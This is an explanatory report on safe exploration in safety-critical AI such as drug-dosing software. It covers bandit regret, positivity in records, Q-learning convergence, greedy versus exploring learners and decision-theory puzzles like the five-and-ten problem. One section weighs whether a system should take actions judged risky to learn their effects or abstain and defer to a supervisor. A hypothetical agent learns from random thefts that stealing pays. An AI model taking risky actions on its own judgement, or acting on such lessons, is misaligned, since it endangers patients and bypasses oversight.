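# Exploration in safety-critical AI: learning the effects of actions a deployed system has never tried

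## Why the effect of an action not taken stays unknown

In automated decision-making, exploration means taking an action partly to learn its effect, when another action looks at least as good on present evidence. A system that recommends films can explore freely because a poor recommendation does little harm. Exploration is harder to defend in safety-critical systems, such as software that sets drug doses, drives a car or runs the cooling of a power station, because their mistakes can injure people or wreck equipment. Such a system records only the results of the actions it takes. If it has always given one dose, it has no direct evidence on whether another would have worked better, and getting that evidence may mean giving someone the other dose. Researchers call this problem safe exploration, the name used in a 2016 list of open problems in AI safety.

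### One patient and two doses

A doctor can give a patient a standard dose (0) or a higher dose (1) of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little of the drug leaves the patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause serious bleeding. Let Y(0) be the outcome this patient would have on the standard dose and Y(1) the outcome on the higher dose. An outcome is 1 if the patient goes a month without a clot or a serious bleed, and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call Y(0) and Y(1) potential outcomes. The effect of the higher dose on this patient is Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 if the patient would avoid both clots and serious bleeds only on the higher dose, −1 if only on the standard dose, and 0 if the outcome would be the same on either.

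If the doctor gives the standard dose, the chart records the outcome under that dose, Y(0), but never the outcome under the other dose, Y(1). Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both values on the same unit (here, the same patient in the same month), so the effect cannot be observed either. A better instrument would not help, because the patient did not receive the other dose that month and there is no outcome to measure.

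Holland describes two ways round the problem, and each rests on assumptions that nobody can fully test. One is to assume that the unit stays the same. An engineer who has watched a pump for years may believe that it responds to the old setting today as it did last week. She can then apply the new setting and treat last week's reading as the result the old setting would have given today. This works only if the response to the old setting does not depend on when she applies it, and having used the old setting does not alter the response to the new one. A pump may come close to meeting both conditions, but a patient who has just had a month of treatment often does not.

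The other way is to estimate the average effect across many patients, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], instead of the effect on a single patient. Some patients get the higher dose and others the standard one, and the difference between the two groups' average outcomes is the estimate.

"Learning a counterfactual" can mean learning what would have happened to this patient on the other dose, which no experiment reveals, or learning the average effect of the other dose in similar patients, which trying the dose can reveal. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 1,000 patients to each dose, and half of the patients in each group do well. The estimated average effect is zero. Perhaps the dose never matters, and half the patients would have done well on either. Or perhaps half the patients do well only on the higher dose, and the other half only on the lower. The trial results would be the same in both cases, and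 even a trial of a million patients could not tell them apart unless somebody found a measurable trait, such as kidney function, that identified the patients who benefit. So when people say that a system must explore to learn counterfactuals, they can only be promising that it will learn average effects.

Even the average effect of a treatment can be misjudged, depending on who receives it. The textbook section *8.1 Need for individual causal effects* gives an invented example in which patients who had surgery lived 11 years on average and the others 5.4, an apparent gain of 5.6 years, although operating on everyone would have shortened lives by two years on average. The two figures differ this much only because the patients who had surgery differed from those who did not. Trials remove this distortion by assigning treatments at random among similar patients. In *8.2 Problem of causal inference*,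 one of the patients, Joyce, would live four years with standard treatment and one year after surgery. A doctor who gives her standard treatment sees her live four years but never learns how long she would have lived after surgery.

### Repeated choices and what they cost

A hospital makes the dosing decision repeatedly, and what it learns from one patient can guide the next decision. The simplest model of this is the bandit problem, a repeated choice that reveals only the chosen action's result. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the standard version, which has K actions, or arms, and T rounds. In each round the algorithm picks an arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that arm's fixed distribution, which the algorithm does not know. For the hospital,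 a round is a patient, an arm is a dose and the reward is Y. The early work on bandits concerned medical trials, and *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) traces the model to a 1933 article by Thompson.

Slivkins calls the hospital's situation bandit feedback and contrasts it with easier ones. An investor who buys one stock can also see how every other stock moved that day, which is full feedback. A shop that makes a sale at one price can infer that the customer would also have bought at any lower price, which is partial feedback. A dosing system gets partial feedback only if someone assumes, for example, that a patient who bled on the standard dose would also have bled on the higher one. Much of what a system can learn about actions it hasn't tried comes from assumptions like this.

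A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. Examples are giving everyone the standard dose, giving a higher dose to patients over 100 kilograms and the standard dose to the rest, and giving the higher dose to one randomly chosen patient in twenty. The baseline policy is the established policy, whose results are known well enough for it to serve as a fallback. In the example, it is the hospital's existing dosing protocol.

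Exploitation means taking the action that looks best so far. A policy that only exploits can go wrong early and stay wrong. If the first two patients on the higher dose happen to bleed, the dose looks bad, so the system stops giving it and gets no further results that could correct that impression. Giving the dose to a third patient anyway would be exploration. This definition is narrower than everyday usage. A doctor who gives the higher dose because she already thinks it is better is not exploring, even though she will learn something from the result.

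Regret measures what all this costs. It is the total reward lost by comparison with a reference policy, usually the best one. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes the reference as an oracle that knows the best answer at every moment. If the best dose has average reward μ\* and the dose given to patient t has average reward μ(aₜ), the regret after T patients is

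R(T) = T μ\* − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

Suppose 80 in 100 patients do well on the standard dose, and a higher dose might raise that to 90 or lower it to 70. A hospital that never tries the higher dose loses nothing if the true figure is 70. If it is 90, the hospital's regret is 100 bad months for every 1,000 patients, and it will never find out. Trying the higher dose on 50 patients leads to about 5 extra bad months if the true figure is 70, and 50 patients would usually be enough to tell 70 from 90. For the simplest setting, where the arms' rewards do not drift and the algorithm sees no differences between patients, the same survey reports a strategy whose regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average regret per patient approaches zero.

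Numbers like these make the loss from a little exploration look small. But the example scores every bad month 0, whether the patient had a fatal bleed or a treatable clot. A sum of rewards can distinguish the two only if the reward's designer scored them differently.

The bandit model assumes that one patient's dose doesn't affect the next patient. It doesn't fit a series of doses for a single patient, because today's dose changes how the blood clots tomorrow, and so which dose is right tomorrow. A Markov decision process models repeated choices in which each action also affects the next situation. It consists of a set of situations (states), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of what comes next depends only on the present state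 and action. If a doctor chooses between two doses each day for 30 days, there are 2³⁰ possible courses of treatment, a little over a billion, and the patient goes through only one of them. Some of the others pass through states that no patient in the hospital has ever been in. An action can also lead to an irreversible state. A bleed in the brain, for example, may cause damage that no later dose can undo.

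### What records can and cannot show

A hospital can learn an action's effect from old records, without experimenting, only if the records meet a condition called positivity, which requires that each action to be evaluated had a non-zero chance of being taken in each kind of situation. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* writes this as P(A = a | C) > 0 for all values of C, where A is the action and C the recorded features of the case. For example, the records provide some evidence about how the higher dose affects patients with weak kidneys if doctors sometimes gave it to such patients. If they never did, the average outcome of that dose in those patients is unidentified, meaning that the data are compatible with many different values of it.

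*A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* includes a counterexample that is easy to adapt to dosing. Each patient starts with a score of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the treatment adds one point. In the records nobody received the treatment, so every final score equals the starting score. Two prediction rules could both predict no change for untreated patients, while for treated patients one correctly adds a point and the other predicts a final score of 0. Both rules fit every record, and would fit any number of further records of untreated patients, because they differ only on treated patients. If the hospital then treats everyone, the true average score is 1.5, but the second rule predicts 0.

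A developer can at least check positivity by counting. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, a study with the same statistical problem in a very different field, notes that positivity is the only one of the usual three assumptions that researchers can check directly against the data, and that without it an estimate must extrapolate. But if only three of 10,000 patients received the higher dose, the records satisfy the condition and still provide almost no evidence about that dose's effect. The weights that analysts use to correct such records also become very large when the probability of receiving the dose is very small.

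The reason an action was never tried also matters. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* distinguishes between treatments that are possible but happen to be missing from the data and those that are impossible by nature, such as a hysterectomy for a biological male. Only the first kind of gap is worth filling. In safety-critical work, that gap often exists because the protocol barred an available dose that somebody thought was dangerous.

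### Uncertain actions and risky ones

An action is uncertain when its effect is unknown, and risky when serious harm is likely enough to matter. Major surgery with a long track record can be risky without being very uncertain, since surgeons know fairly well how many patients die of it. Moving a well-tolerated tablet from morning to evening may have an unknown effect but little chance of causing serious harm.

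People tend to judge untried actions to be dangerous, partly because without any trials there are no outcome data to rule out a high rate of harm. Even after ten patients have been treated without a serious bleed, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious bleeding is about 26%. Anyone who plans for the worst case that the data allow will therefore treat a new dose as dangerous, even if it is harmless.

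Actions usually go untried for a reason. If experienced doctors have avoided a dose for thirty years, that is some evidence against it, though it is hard to say how much. They may have known of a mechanism by which it causes bleeding, or they may have been following a habit that began with an older version of the drug. The outcome records look the same either way. Other evidence, such as laboratory work or results with a related drug, can sometimes show which explanation is right before anybody takes the dose. Trying the dose would reduce the uncertainty, but it would expose the first patient to whatever risk the dose carries.

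### Learning in deployment and learning between releases

Some systems learn while deployed. In that case, the dosing software updates its policy after each patient and uses the new version for the next. Other systems run a frozen policy, applying the same rule to every patient until the developer releases a new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises both arrangements. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; the FDA now lists a version dated August 2025) covers devices with models that software modifies automatically ("continuous learning") and devices with modifications that go through human review or decision. Under this non-binding guidance, a manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance, with the methods for testing them and an assessment of their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer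 can make those changes without a new submission for each.

A system with a frozen policy does not learn from the cases it handles, so the developer does the exploring. A frozen policy that always gives the standard dose to patients with weak kidneys produces the same one-sided records as a learning system that does so. To learn the effect of a higher dose, the developer has to run a trial, build some randomness into the released policy, find hospitals where doctors already vary the dose, or rely on a simulator. Without any of these, the next release that raises the dose is the experiment, and it may reach thousands of patients at once. Freezing the policy does give the developer time to think and other people a chance to examine the evidence before the change reaches anyone.

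A system that learns while deployed has no such pause unless its designers build one in, and its errors can reinforce themselves. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, *Article 15* (European Commission) will require developers of those that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. A plausible example of such a loop is the dosing system that drops a good dose after two unlucky patients and so never collects the results that would correct it.

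One view is that a system in charge of a treatment, a vehicle or a plant, or the developer acting for it, must sometimes take an action judged risky to learn what it does, because otherwise the system may never discover that its usual way of acting is worse. Another is that the system should abstain by declining the task action and taking a default assumed to be safe. It could also ask a supervisor, learn from existing records and simulators, or try the action within limits calculated beforehand on the harm this may cause.

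## The case that systems must sometimes try actions they judge risky

People who think a safety-critical system must sometimes explore usually begin with a system that never does. Suppose doctors know from long use that an old treatment works in 50% of patients. A new treatment would work in 60%, but nobody knows this yet. The software that chooses between them starts from a uniform prior for the new treatment, which means that every success rate from 0 to 100% counts as equally likely. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, describes this as the conventional assumption and gives the updating rule. After s successes and f failures, the estimated success rate is

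(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

Before anyone has received the new treatment, its estimated success rate is 1/2, the same as the old treatment's. If the software breaks ties in favour of the new treatment, the first patient gets it. If the treatment fails, the estimate drops to 1/3, and a system that only exploits goes back to the old treatment permanently. The probability of this happening with the first patient alone is 0.4.

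The system can still abandon the new treatment after an early success, because it does so as soon as failures outnumber successes. By a standard result on random walks, the chance of that ever happening is 0.4/0.6, or two in three. If it happens early, there will be about 1,000 fewer good outcomes over 10,000 patients. Overestimating the new treatment because of early luck causes no comparable loss, because the system keeps using it and later results bring the estimate down.

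Greedy systems, which always exploit, can fail even when they start with a moderate amount of data. Researchers had long believed that such failures were much more general, but Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) knew of no general proof and gave one in *Bandit Social Learning*. In the familiar example, a greedy system never uses the better arm if all its initial samples of that arm fail, which becomes exponentially less likely as the number of samples grows. Their proof essentially removes that exponential dependence.

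They also found that pessimistic choosers, which score each arm below its average so far, are about as likely to fail as greedy ones, whatever the degree of pessimism. This matters for safety-critical work, where engineers tend to score an action by the bad end of the range the data allow. Optimism works better, and can help a great deal even if only a small fraction of choices are optimistic.

These failures can be hard to spot. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an example in which the greedy system has a 0.81 probability of losing nothing after its first pulls and at least a 0.01 probability of failing to find the best arm. A developer who watched ten copies could easily see nothing wrong.

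### Even the best learner can stop too soon

After one failure, trying the new treatment at least once more is still the better choice by the system's own estimates, provided enough patients are still to come. Giving it to one more patient loses 1/6 of a good outcome on average, the difference between 1/2 for the old treatment and 1/3 for the new one. If that patient does badly, the system can return to the old treatment. If the patient does well, which has an estimated chance of 1/3, the estimate for the new treatment returns to 1/2, so trying it again is no worse on average than using the old one. Another success, with a chance of 1/2, would raise the estimate to 3/5, and each later patient would then gain 1/10 of a good outcome on average. The chance of both successes is 1/6, so the average gain over n later patients is n/60, which exceeds the initial loss when n is more than ten.

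A system that does this calculation in full, over every possible sequence of future results, is an optimal Bayesian learner. It explores whenever the expected benefit to later patients exceeds the expected loss now. Jacko explains that the balance depends on how many patients are still to come or how steeply the designer discounts later ones.

Even this learner can settle on the wrong action for good. Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) first showed this for a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) gives the general form, in which the optimal policy tries the other actions a finite number of times and then stays with one, which may not be the best.

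A variant of the treatment example shows how this happens. Suppose the new treatment's success rate is either 60% or 40%, with even odds at the start, and each patient counts 1% less than the one before. Each failure multiplies the odds on 60% by 2/3, and each success multiplies them by 3/2. The best policy gives up on the new treatment once failures outnumber successes by six, when the probability that it is the better treatment has fallen to about 8%. If the new treatment is better, the chance of ever reaching that margin is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. A greedy system would give up at a margin of one, which it would reach with probability 2/3 even if the new treatment were better. If each patient counts only 0.1% less than the one before, the best policy waits for a margin of eleven, and the chance of wrongly giving up is about 1%.

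Advocates of exploration cannot promise that a well-designed learner will find the truth. When it stops exploring, it has made no error by its own standard, because the immediate loss from another trial would exceed its discounted benefit. Someone who cares as much about the thousandth patient as about the first would explore for longer. Easley and Kiefer (1989) showed in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* that a policy as close to optimal as one likes can always learn any parameter the data can identify, although other policies equally close to optimal behave very differently in the long run. In their model, a designer can therefore ensure that the system eventually learns the truth while giving up very little expected reward.

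### How much trying a good rule requires

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, asked how often a good rule has to use the worse arm. They considered only rules that do well whichever arm is best, meaning that regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of patients, T, for every combination of success rates. If the worse treatment has success rate p and the best has rate q, any such rule must, for large T, give the worse treatment on average to at least about

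ln T / KL(p, q)

patients. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one result from the worse treatment provides, on average, that its rate is p and not q. For outcomes that are either success or failure,

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.0204. Dividing the natural logarithm of 10,000, which is 9.21, by 0.0204 gives about 450. So about 450 of 10,000 patients receive the worse treatment, and about 45 fewer patients have good outcomes than if everyone had received the better one.

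The logarithm arises because permanently rejecting a good treatment causes a loss proportional to T, so the rule must reduce the chance of doing so to about 1/T. After n patients on a treatment, the chance that a treatment as good as the best would have produced results as poor as those observed is roughly e^(−n·KL), so reaching 1/T takes roughly ln T / KL patients. A smaller gap between the treatments makes KL smaller, and the rule then needs more patients.

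The figure of 450 applies when both success rates are unknown at the start. In the stuck-learner example, doctors already know that the old treatment works in 50% of patients, so a good rule doesn't have to keep testing it if the new one is better. But if the new treatment is worse, some patients must still receive it: about 460 of 10,000 by the same formula, if it worked in only 40%. This part of the theory bears most directly on risky actions, because a rule that would reliably discover a good new treatment must also give a bad one to a fair number of people.

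The bound does not apply to the rule of always using the old treatment. Lai and Robbins excluded such rules because regret under them grows in proportion to T whenever the new treatment is better. Their theorem therefore gives a minimum regret for rules that do well in every case, but it does not settle whether a hospital should want such a rule.

Prior knowledge can reduce the losses from exploration. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) studied a two-armed problem in which the system knows the best arm's average reward and the gap Δ between the arms, but not which arm is better. Their algorithm's regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ, however long it runs. For a gap of 0.1, the hospital would lose at most about 160 good outcomes, whether it treats ten thousand patients or ten million. But one rarely knows the size of an improvement before knowing which treatment provides it.

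The bound is also asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as T grows without limit, so 450 is not a strict minimum for 10,000 patients. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) showed that regret grows almost linearly at first, while the system has too few results to tell the arms apart. Regret grows logarithmically only in a final phase, which many applications may never reach. In the paper's simulation of six arms with success rates between 0.5% and 5%, the regret of a standard algorithm stayed below the asymptotic bound unless T was extremely large. The paper also gives a much weaker bound that applies at every T. For any rule, there is some pair of treatments on which it loses at least √(2T)/20 good outcomes on average, which is about 7 in 10,000 patients.

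### Weighing trial patients against later ones

Most developers would run a trial and then decide, rather than let a system explore one patient at a time indefinitely. Suppose the evidence suggests that a new treatment is probably worse than the old one, with an 80% chance of lowering the success rate by 10 percentage points and a 20% chance of raising it by 5. For a single patient, the new treatment is a poor choice because it lowers the expected chance of success by 7 percentage points. Suppose also that a trial would enrol 100 patients and 10,000 more would follow.

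If the trial shows the treatment to be better, all the later patients get it. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.05 × 10,000, or 100 good outcomes, not counting the small gain to the trial patients if the treatment is better. The expected loss among the trial patients is 0.8 × 0.10 × 100, or 8 good outcomes. The trial would be worth running with only 800 later patients, or with 10,000 and a chance of success as low as 2%. The strongest argument for trying an action judged risky is that a hospital that refuses every treatment with a negative expected effect for the next patient will miss trials with large expected benefits.

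The calculation assumes that the harm is bounded. At worst, the success rate drops by 10 points among 100 people, an expected loss of 10 good outcomes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster as bad as losing 92,000 good outcomes would cancel the whole net gain, and 100 trial patients would be far too few to rule out a chance that small. Stopping a medical trial early usually contains the damage, but an experiment on a power station may have no such limit. A theorem shows that an agent that tries everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

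The calculation also gives present and future people equal weight. The trial patients bear the expected loss while other people get nearly all the benefit, which is one reason trials need the patients' consent. The trial is still worth running if each later patient counts for only a tenth as much as a trial patient. But with the steady discount of 1% per patient used earlier, the expected gain falls to about 0.4 good outcomes and the expected loss to about 5, so the hospital should not run the trial.

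Finally, the calculation assumes that the trial is conclusive, but 100 patients are not quite enough for that. If the old treatment works in 50% of patients and the new one in either 55% or 40%, the hospital does best to adopt the new one after 51 or more successes. It will then miss a real improvement about 18% of the time and adopt a worse treatment just under 2% of the time. These mistakes reduce the net gain from 92 good outcomes to about 60. Sampling error therefore weakens the case but does not overturn it. A trial could do more damage if it measured the wrong outcome or enrolled patients unlike those treated later, and the calculation would not reveal either problem.

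### Can ordinary variety do the exploring?

The most serious technical objection is that a system can get the data it needs on every action without exploring deliberately. Because patients differ, a new treatment may look better for some and the old one for others. A greedy system, which always gives each patient the treatment that looks best, will then use both and learn about both.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that a greedy system, which always chooses the action it estimates to be best, can work. Their motivation was partly medical, since giving a patient a treatment other than the estimated best may be unethical. In their model, the system receives a patient's features, such as age and kidney function, before it chooses, and the average reward of each treatment is a weighted sum of those features. With two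 treatments and sufficiently varied patients, the greedy system's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

They call the crucial condition covariate diversity. It requires a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]

is at least λ₀. The term 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} keeps only the patients on one side of a plane through the origin. However the plane cuts, the patients on that side must still vary in every direction. Comparing the estimated rewards of two treatments always divides patients along such a plane, so each treatment keeps receiving a varied group, even while the estimates are badly wrong. The chance that any given patient gets a particular treatment never falls below λ₀/x², where x is the greatest length a feature vector can have.

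Covariate diversity fails if the model has an intercept, a part of the treatment's effect that is the same for everyone. With an intercept, the estimates can favor one treatment for every patient, so the other is never tried and the learner gets stuck as before, even with more data about each patient. The same reasoning applied to the true rewards shows that, under covariate diversity, each treatment is the best choice for some share of patients. A developer who is unsure whether an untried dose is right for anyone cannot assume this.

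The guarantee also no longer holds with more than two treatments. The greedy system may still succeed, and Bastani and colleagues derive a minimum probability that it will. Less noise and more initial samples improve the odds. The algorithm is also not entirely "exploration-free". Its choices are essentially random until it has enough results to fit its first estimates, so in a hospital it would be experimenting on the first patients.

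*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018) extends the result to cases that an adversary chooses and random noise then alters. Bastani and colleagues report that greedy choice can still achieve the best rate in this setting, even with little noise. They also cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues (2018) on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. That is good evidence that deliberate exploration often wastes effort, though the count doesn't measure how much worse the greedy algorithm did on the rest.

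Banihashem and colleagues replied that the positive results depend on very strong assumptions about the diversity of cases and the form of the rewards. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) identifies which reward structures let a greedy system succeed in the long run and which can trap it on a decoy arm. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarises this line of work, reporting that greedy systems typically have a positive probability of failure when the set of arms is fixed, and that their main successes are in linear problems with varied cases.

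The objection is therefore strongest where an action already looks best in some situations. A cooling plant's controller might use one pump setting on hot days and another on cool days, and so learn about both without experimenting. Varied conditions help much less with an action judged too risky in every situation, because a greedy system never takes it.

Bastani and colleagues propose a compromise called Greedy-First, which starts greedy and, after an initial period, repeatedly checks whether each treatment is receiving enough varied patients for its estimates to converge. If one isn't, the system switches to an algorithm that explores deliberately. Greedy-First's regret grows only logarithmically even without covariate diversity, and it explores less on average than algorithms that always explore. They note that a developer could instead have a person decide what to do when the check fails.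 That person would have to choose between giving the neglected treatment to randomly selected patients and dropping it on the evidence so far.

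## What decision models assume about agents that always act

In the models described above, the software must give every patient a treatment. It cannot wait a day or hand the case to a doctor. Theorems about what it learns also usually require it to keep using every treatment. This report calls these two premises the "always-act assumption", which is not a standard term. Researchers rarely state the first, and the second, if stated, tends to appear in a list of technical conditions.

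Decision models assume, first, that the agent picks a task action from a fixed list at every step and cannot abstain, wait or hand over. A Markov decision process builds this in, because a policy has to return one of the listed actions in every state. A designer can add "do nothing" or "call the operator" to the list, but she then has to specify what happens next, and doing nothing usually has consequences. For example, a patient who gets no anticoagulant may have a clot. Abstaining also leaves a gap in the data. In the bandit model in *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026), an agent that abstains learns nothing about the reward it would have received for acting.

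The second part of the assumption is that the agent takes every available action with positive probability or, in a weaker version, infinitely often. Without this, a common learning method loses its guarantee and a common formula for choosing actions stops making sense.

### Why Q-learning must keep trying every action

Q-learning is a standard way to learn a policy for a Markov decision process. The software keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s. Each entry estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, if the agent takes action a now and the best actions afterwards. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates one entry:

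Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here α is the step size, between 0 and 1, γ is the discount on later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. All other entries stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual theorem that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, and the step sizes for each pair add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

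Suppose the software starts with an estimate of 0.5 for the value of the higher dose in patients with weak kidneys, and never gives them that dose. After a million patients the estimate is still 0.5, whether the true value is 0.9 or 0.1. The error can also spread to the estimates for other actions. If the true value is 0.8 for the standard dose and 0.9 for the higher dose, the software calculates the maximum as 0.8, so it undervalues every earlier action that might bring a patient to that state.

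No finite number of visits to a state-action pair is enough to guarantee that Q-learning converges. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that a pair's step sizes can add up to infinity only if the agent visits it infinitely often. If their sum is finite, part of the starting guess may never leave the estimate. With steps of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the guess would permanently keep about 58% of its weight.

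The agent does not have to explore at a constant rate. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes policies for a related method, SARSA, that become greedy in the limit but explore infinitely often. Suppose the software tries a random dose on patient number t with probability 1/t. It will try about ten random doses on the first 10,000 patients, and the expected total will keep growing without limit. If the probability is 1/t², the expected total never exceeds 1.65, and the software eventually stops exploring for good.

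The convergence theorem covers only the values that the estimates eventually approach, so a run can satisfy it even if thousands of patients bled during that run.

### Actions with probability zero

An agent can also choose by conditional expected utility. For each action a, it adds up the utilities of the possible outcomes o, weighted by how likely each outcome is given that action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o), where P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a).

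If the agent is certain that it will not take action a, then P(a) = 0 and the fraction is 0/0, so the action's expected utility is undefined, not low. The positivity assumption rules out the same zero in medical records, where it would come from what doctors did rather than from what the agent knows about itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, where an accurate enough description of the world gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take.

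Most engineering software avoids the division. A car's planner sets the steering angle to each candidate value in a model of the road and computes what follows. Causal decision theory formalises this by cutting the links between an action and its causes, setting the action directly and tracing its effects. Soares and Fallenstein object that it is not always obvious how to draw a causal model in which the agent's action is a single node. The planner's model also still has to rely on assumptions to predict the effects of an untried action.

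### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows too much about itself can reach a definite wrong answer, not only an undefined one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the code of its small universe, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten.

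If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the five, although one would expect it to take the ten. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose a proof of P exists. The agent finds it and takes the five, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the ten. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this implication by examining its own code. Löb showed in 1955 that a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P does exist, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

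Demski and Garrabrant concede that the set-up is slightly rigged, since this agent takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. A more even-handed agent, which looks for any proof of what taking each bill would lead to and starts with the shortest, takes the ten in this simple universe. But if the universe is harder to predict, the shortest proof can again be spurious. Making the agent only 95% sure that it is in this situation doesn't help much, because the argument still applies in the case it considers 95% likely.

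Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody has a satisfactory theory of what "would happen" if an agent did something it is not going to do. They say they are not predicting that intelligent machines will get stuck this way, and no dosing system chooses doses by searching for proofs about its own code. The agent in the example is stuck much as the greedy dosing software is, except that it already has a complete description of its world, so more data or thought would not help.

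### When an action happens only by malfunction

A real agent may never be quite certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. The conditional probabilities are then defined, but not necessarily sensible. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and damage subtracts 20. Since going right always involves damage, its conditional expected utility is 10 − 20 = −10. The agent therefore goes left, so it only ever goes right when damaged. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version in which the agent, imagining that it had taken the best action, would pay a large sum to have itself reset.

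A hospital could make the same mistake with its records. If patients receive the higher dose only when an infusion pump fails, their outcomes reflect the combined effects of the dose and anything else that goes wrong during the failure.

### Epsilon-exploration and what it still gets wrong

The usual remedy is epsilon-exploration, which forces the agent to take every action with some small probability, ε. Suppose the agent on the path goes right at random 1% of the time, and a cosmic ray sends it right once in a million. Then only about one right turn in 10,000 involves damage, and the expected utility of going right is about 9.998, so the agent learns that the right path is better. Because every action has a nonzero probability, the agent can meet Q-learning's condition as long as it keeps returning to every state.

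Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploratory steps as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. They suggest that the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure what it is about to do.

Even then, exploration shows only what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably. Their example is an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants somebody who would never steal. One random theft might go well, since the interviewer could not have predicted it and may not think a one-off worth punishing. Random thefts therefore teach the agent that stealing works out well, even though an agent with a policy of stealing would not get the job. A milder version could happen on the road.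 Other drivers brake if a car forces its way into a junction once in a thousand times, but if it did so every time, local drivers would come to expect it and might respond quite differently.

A more basic problem with epsilon-exploration in safety-critical systems is that it ignores how bad an action might be. A car that makes ten decisions a second, one in a thousand of them random, would take a random action every 100 seconds on average. A designer could exclude the dangerous actions, but they would then have probability zero again, and the theorems would guarantee nothing about the car's estimates for them.

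### Judging predictions instead of untaken actions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do without counterfactual rewards altogether. In their model, an option that the agent does not take has no reward, known or unknown. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option in every round and predicts the reward for taking it. A bounded rational inductive agent, as they define it, meets two conditions:

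- In the long run, its own estimates of reward do not exceed, on average, what it actually receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation, and the total shortfall of actual reward against predicted reward grows without limit. Otherwise the agent has to stop rejecting it.

In one example, an agent chooses between two options. The first gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows its own choice in advance runs into a contradiction, because whichever option it chooses, the other would give more. A bounded rational inductive agent learns to take the first option nearly always, without taking into account the reward of 1 that the second would have given. The hypothesis "take the first option and get 0.5" is always right, so the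 agent can reject it only finitely many times. Its estimated and actual rewards must therefore eventually average at least 0.5.

The paper also shows how to build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis has an account, and its bid is the reward it predicts, capped at its balance. The algorithm follows the hypothesis with the highest bid, deducts the bid from its account and adds the actual reward. Every account also receives an allowance that shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so even a hypothesis with a poor record eventually gets another test. In the paper's example of a suitable allowance, the total allowance per account grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so tests of a hypothesis that falls short by the same amount each time become very rare.

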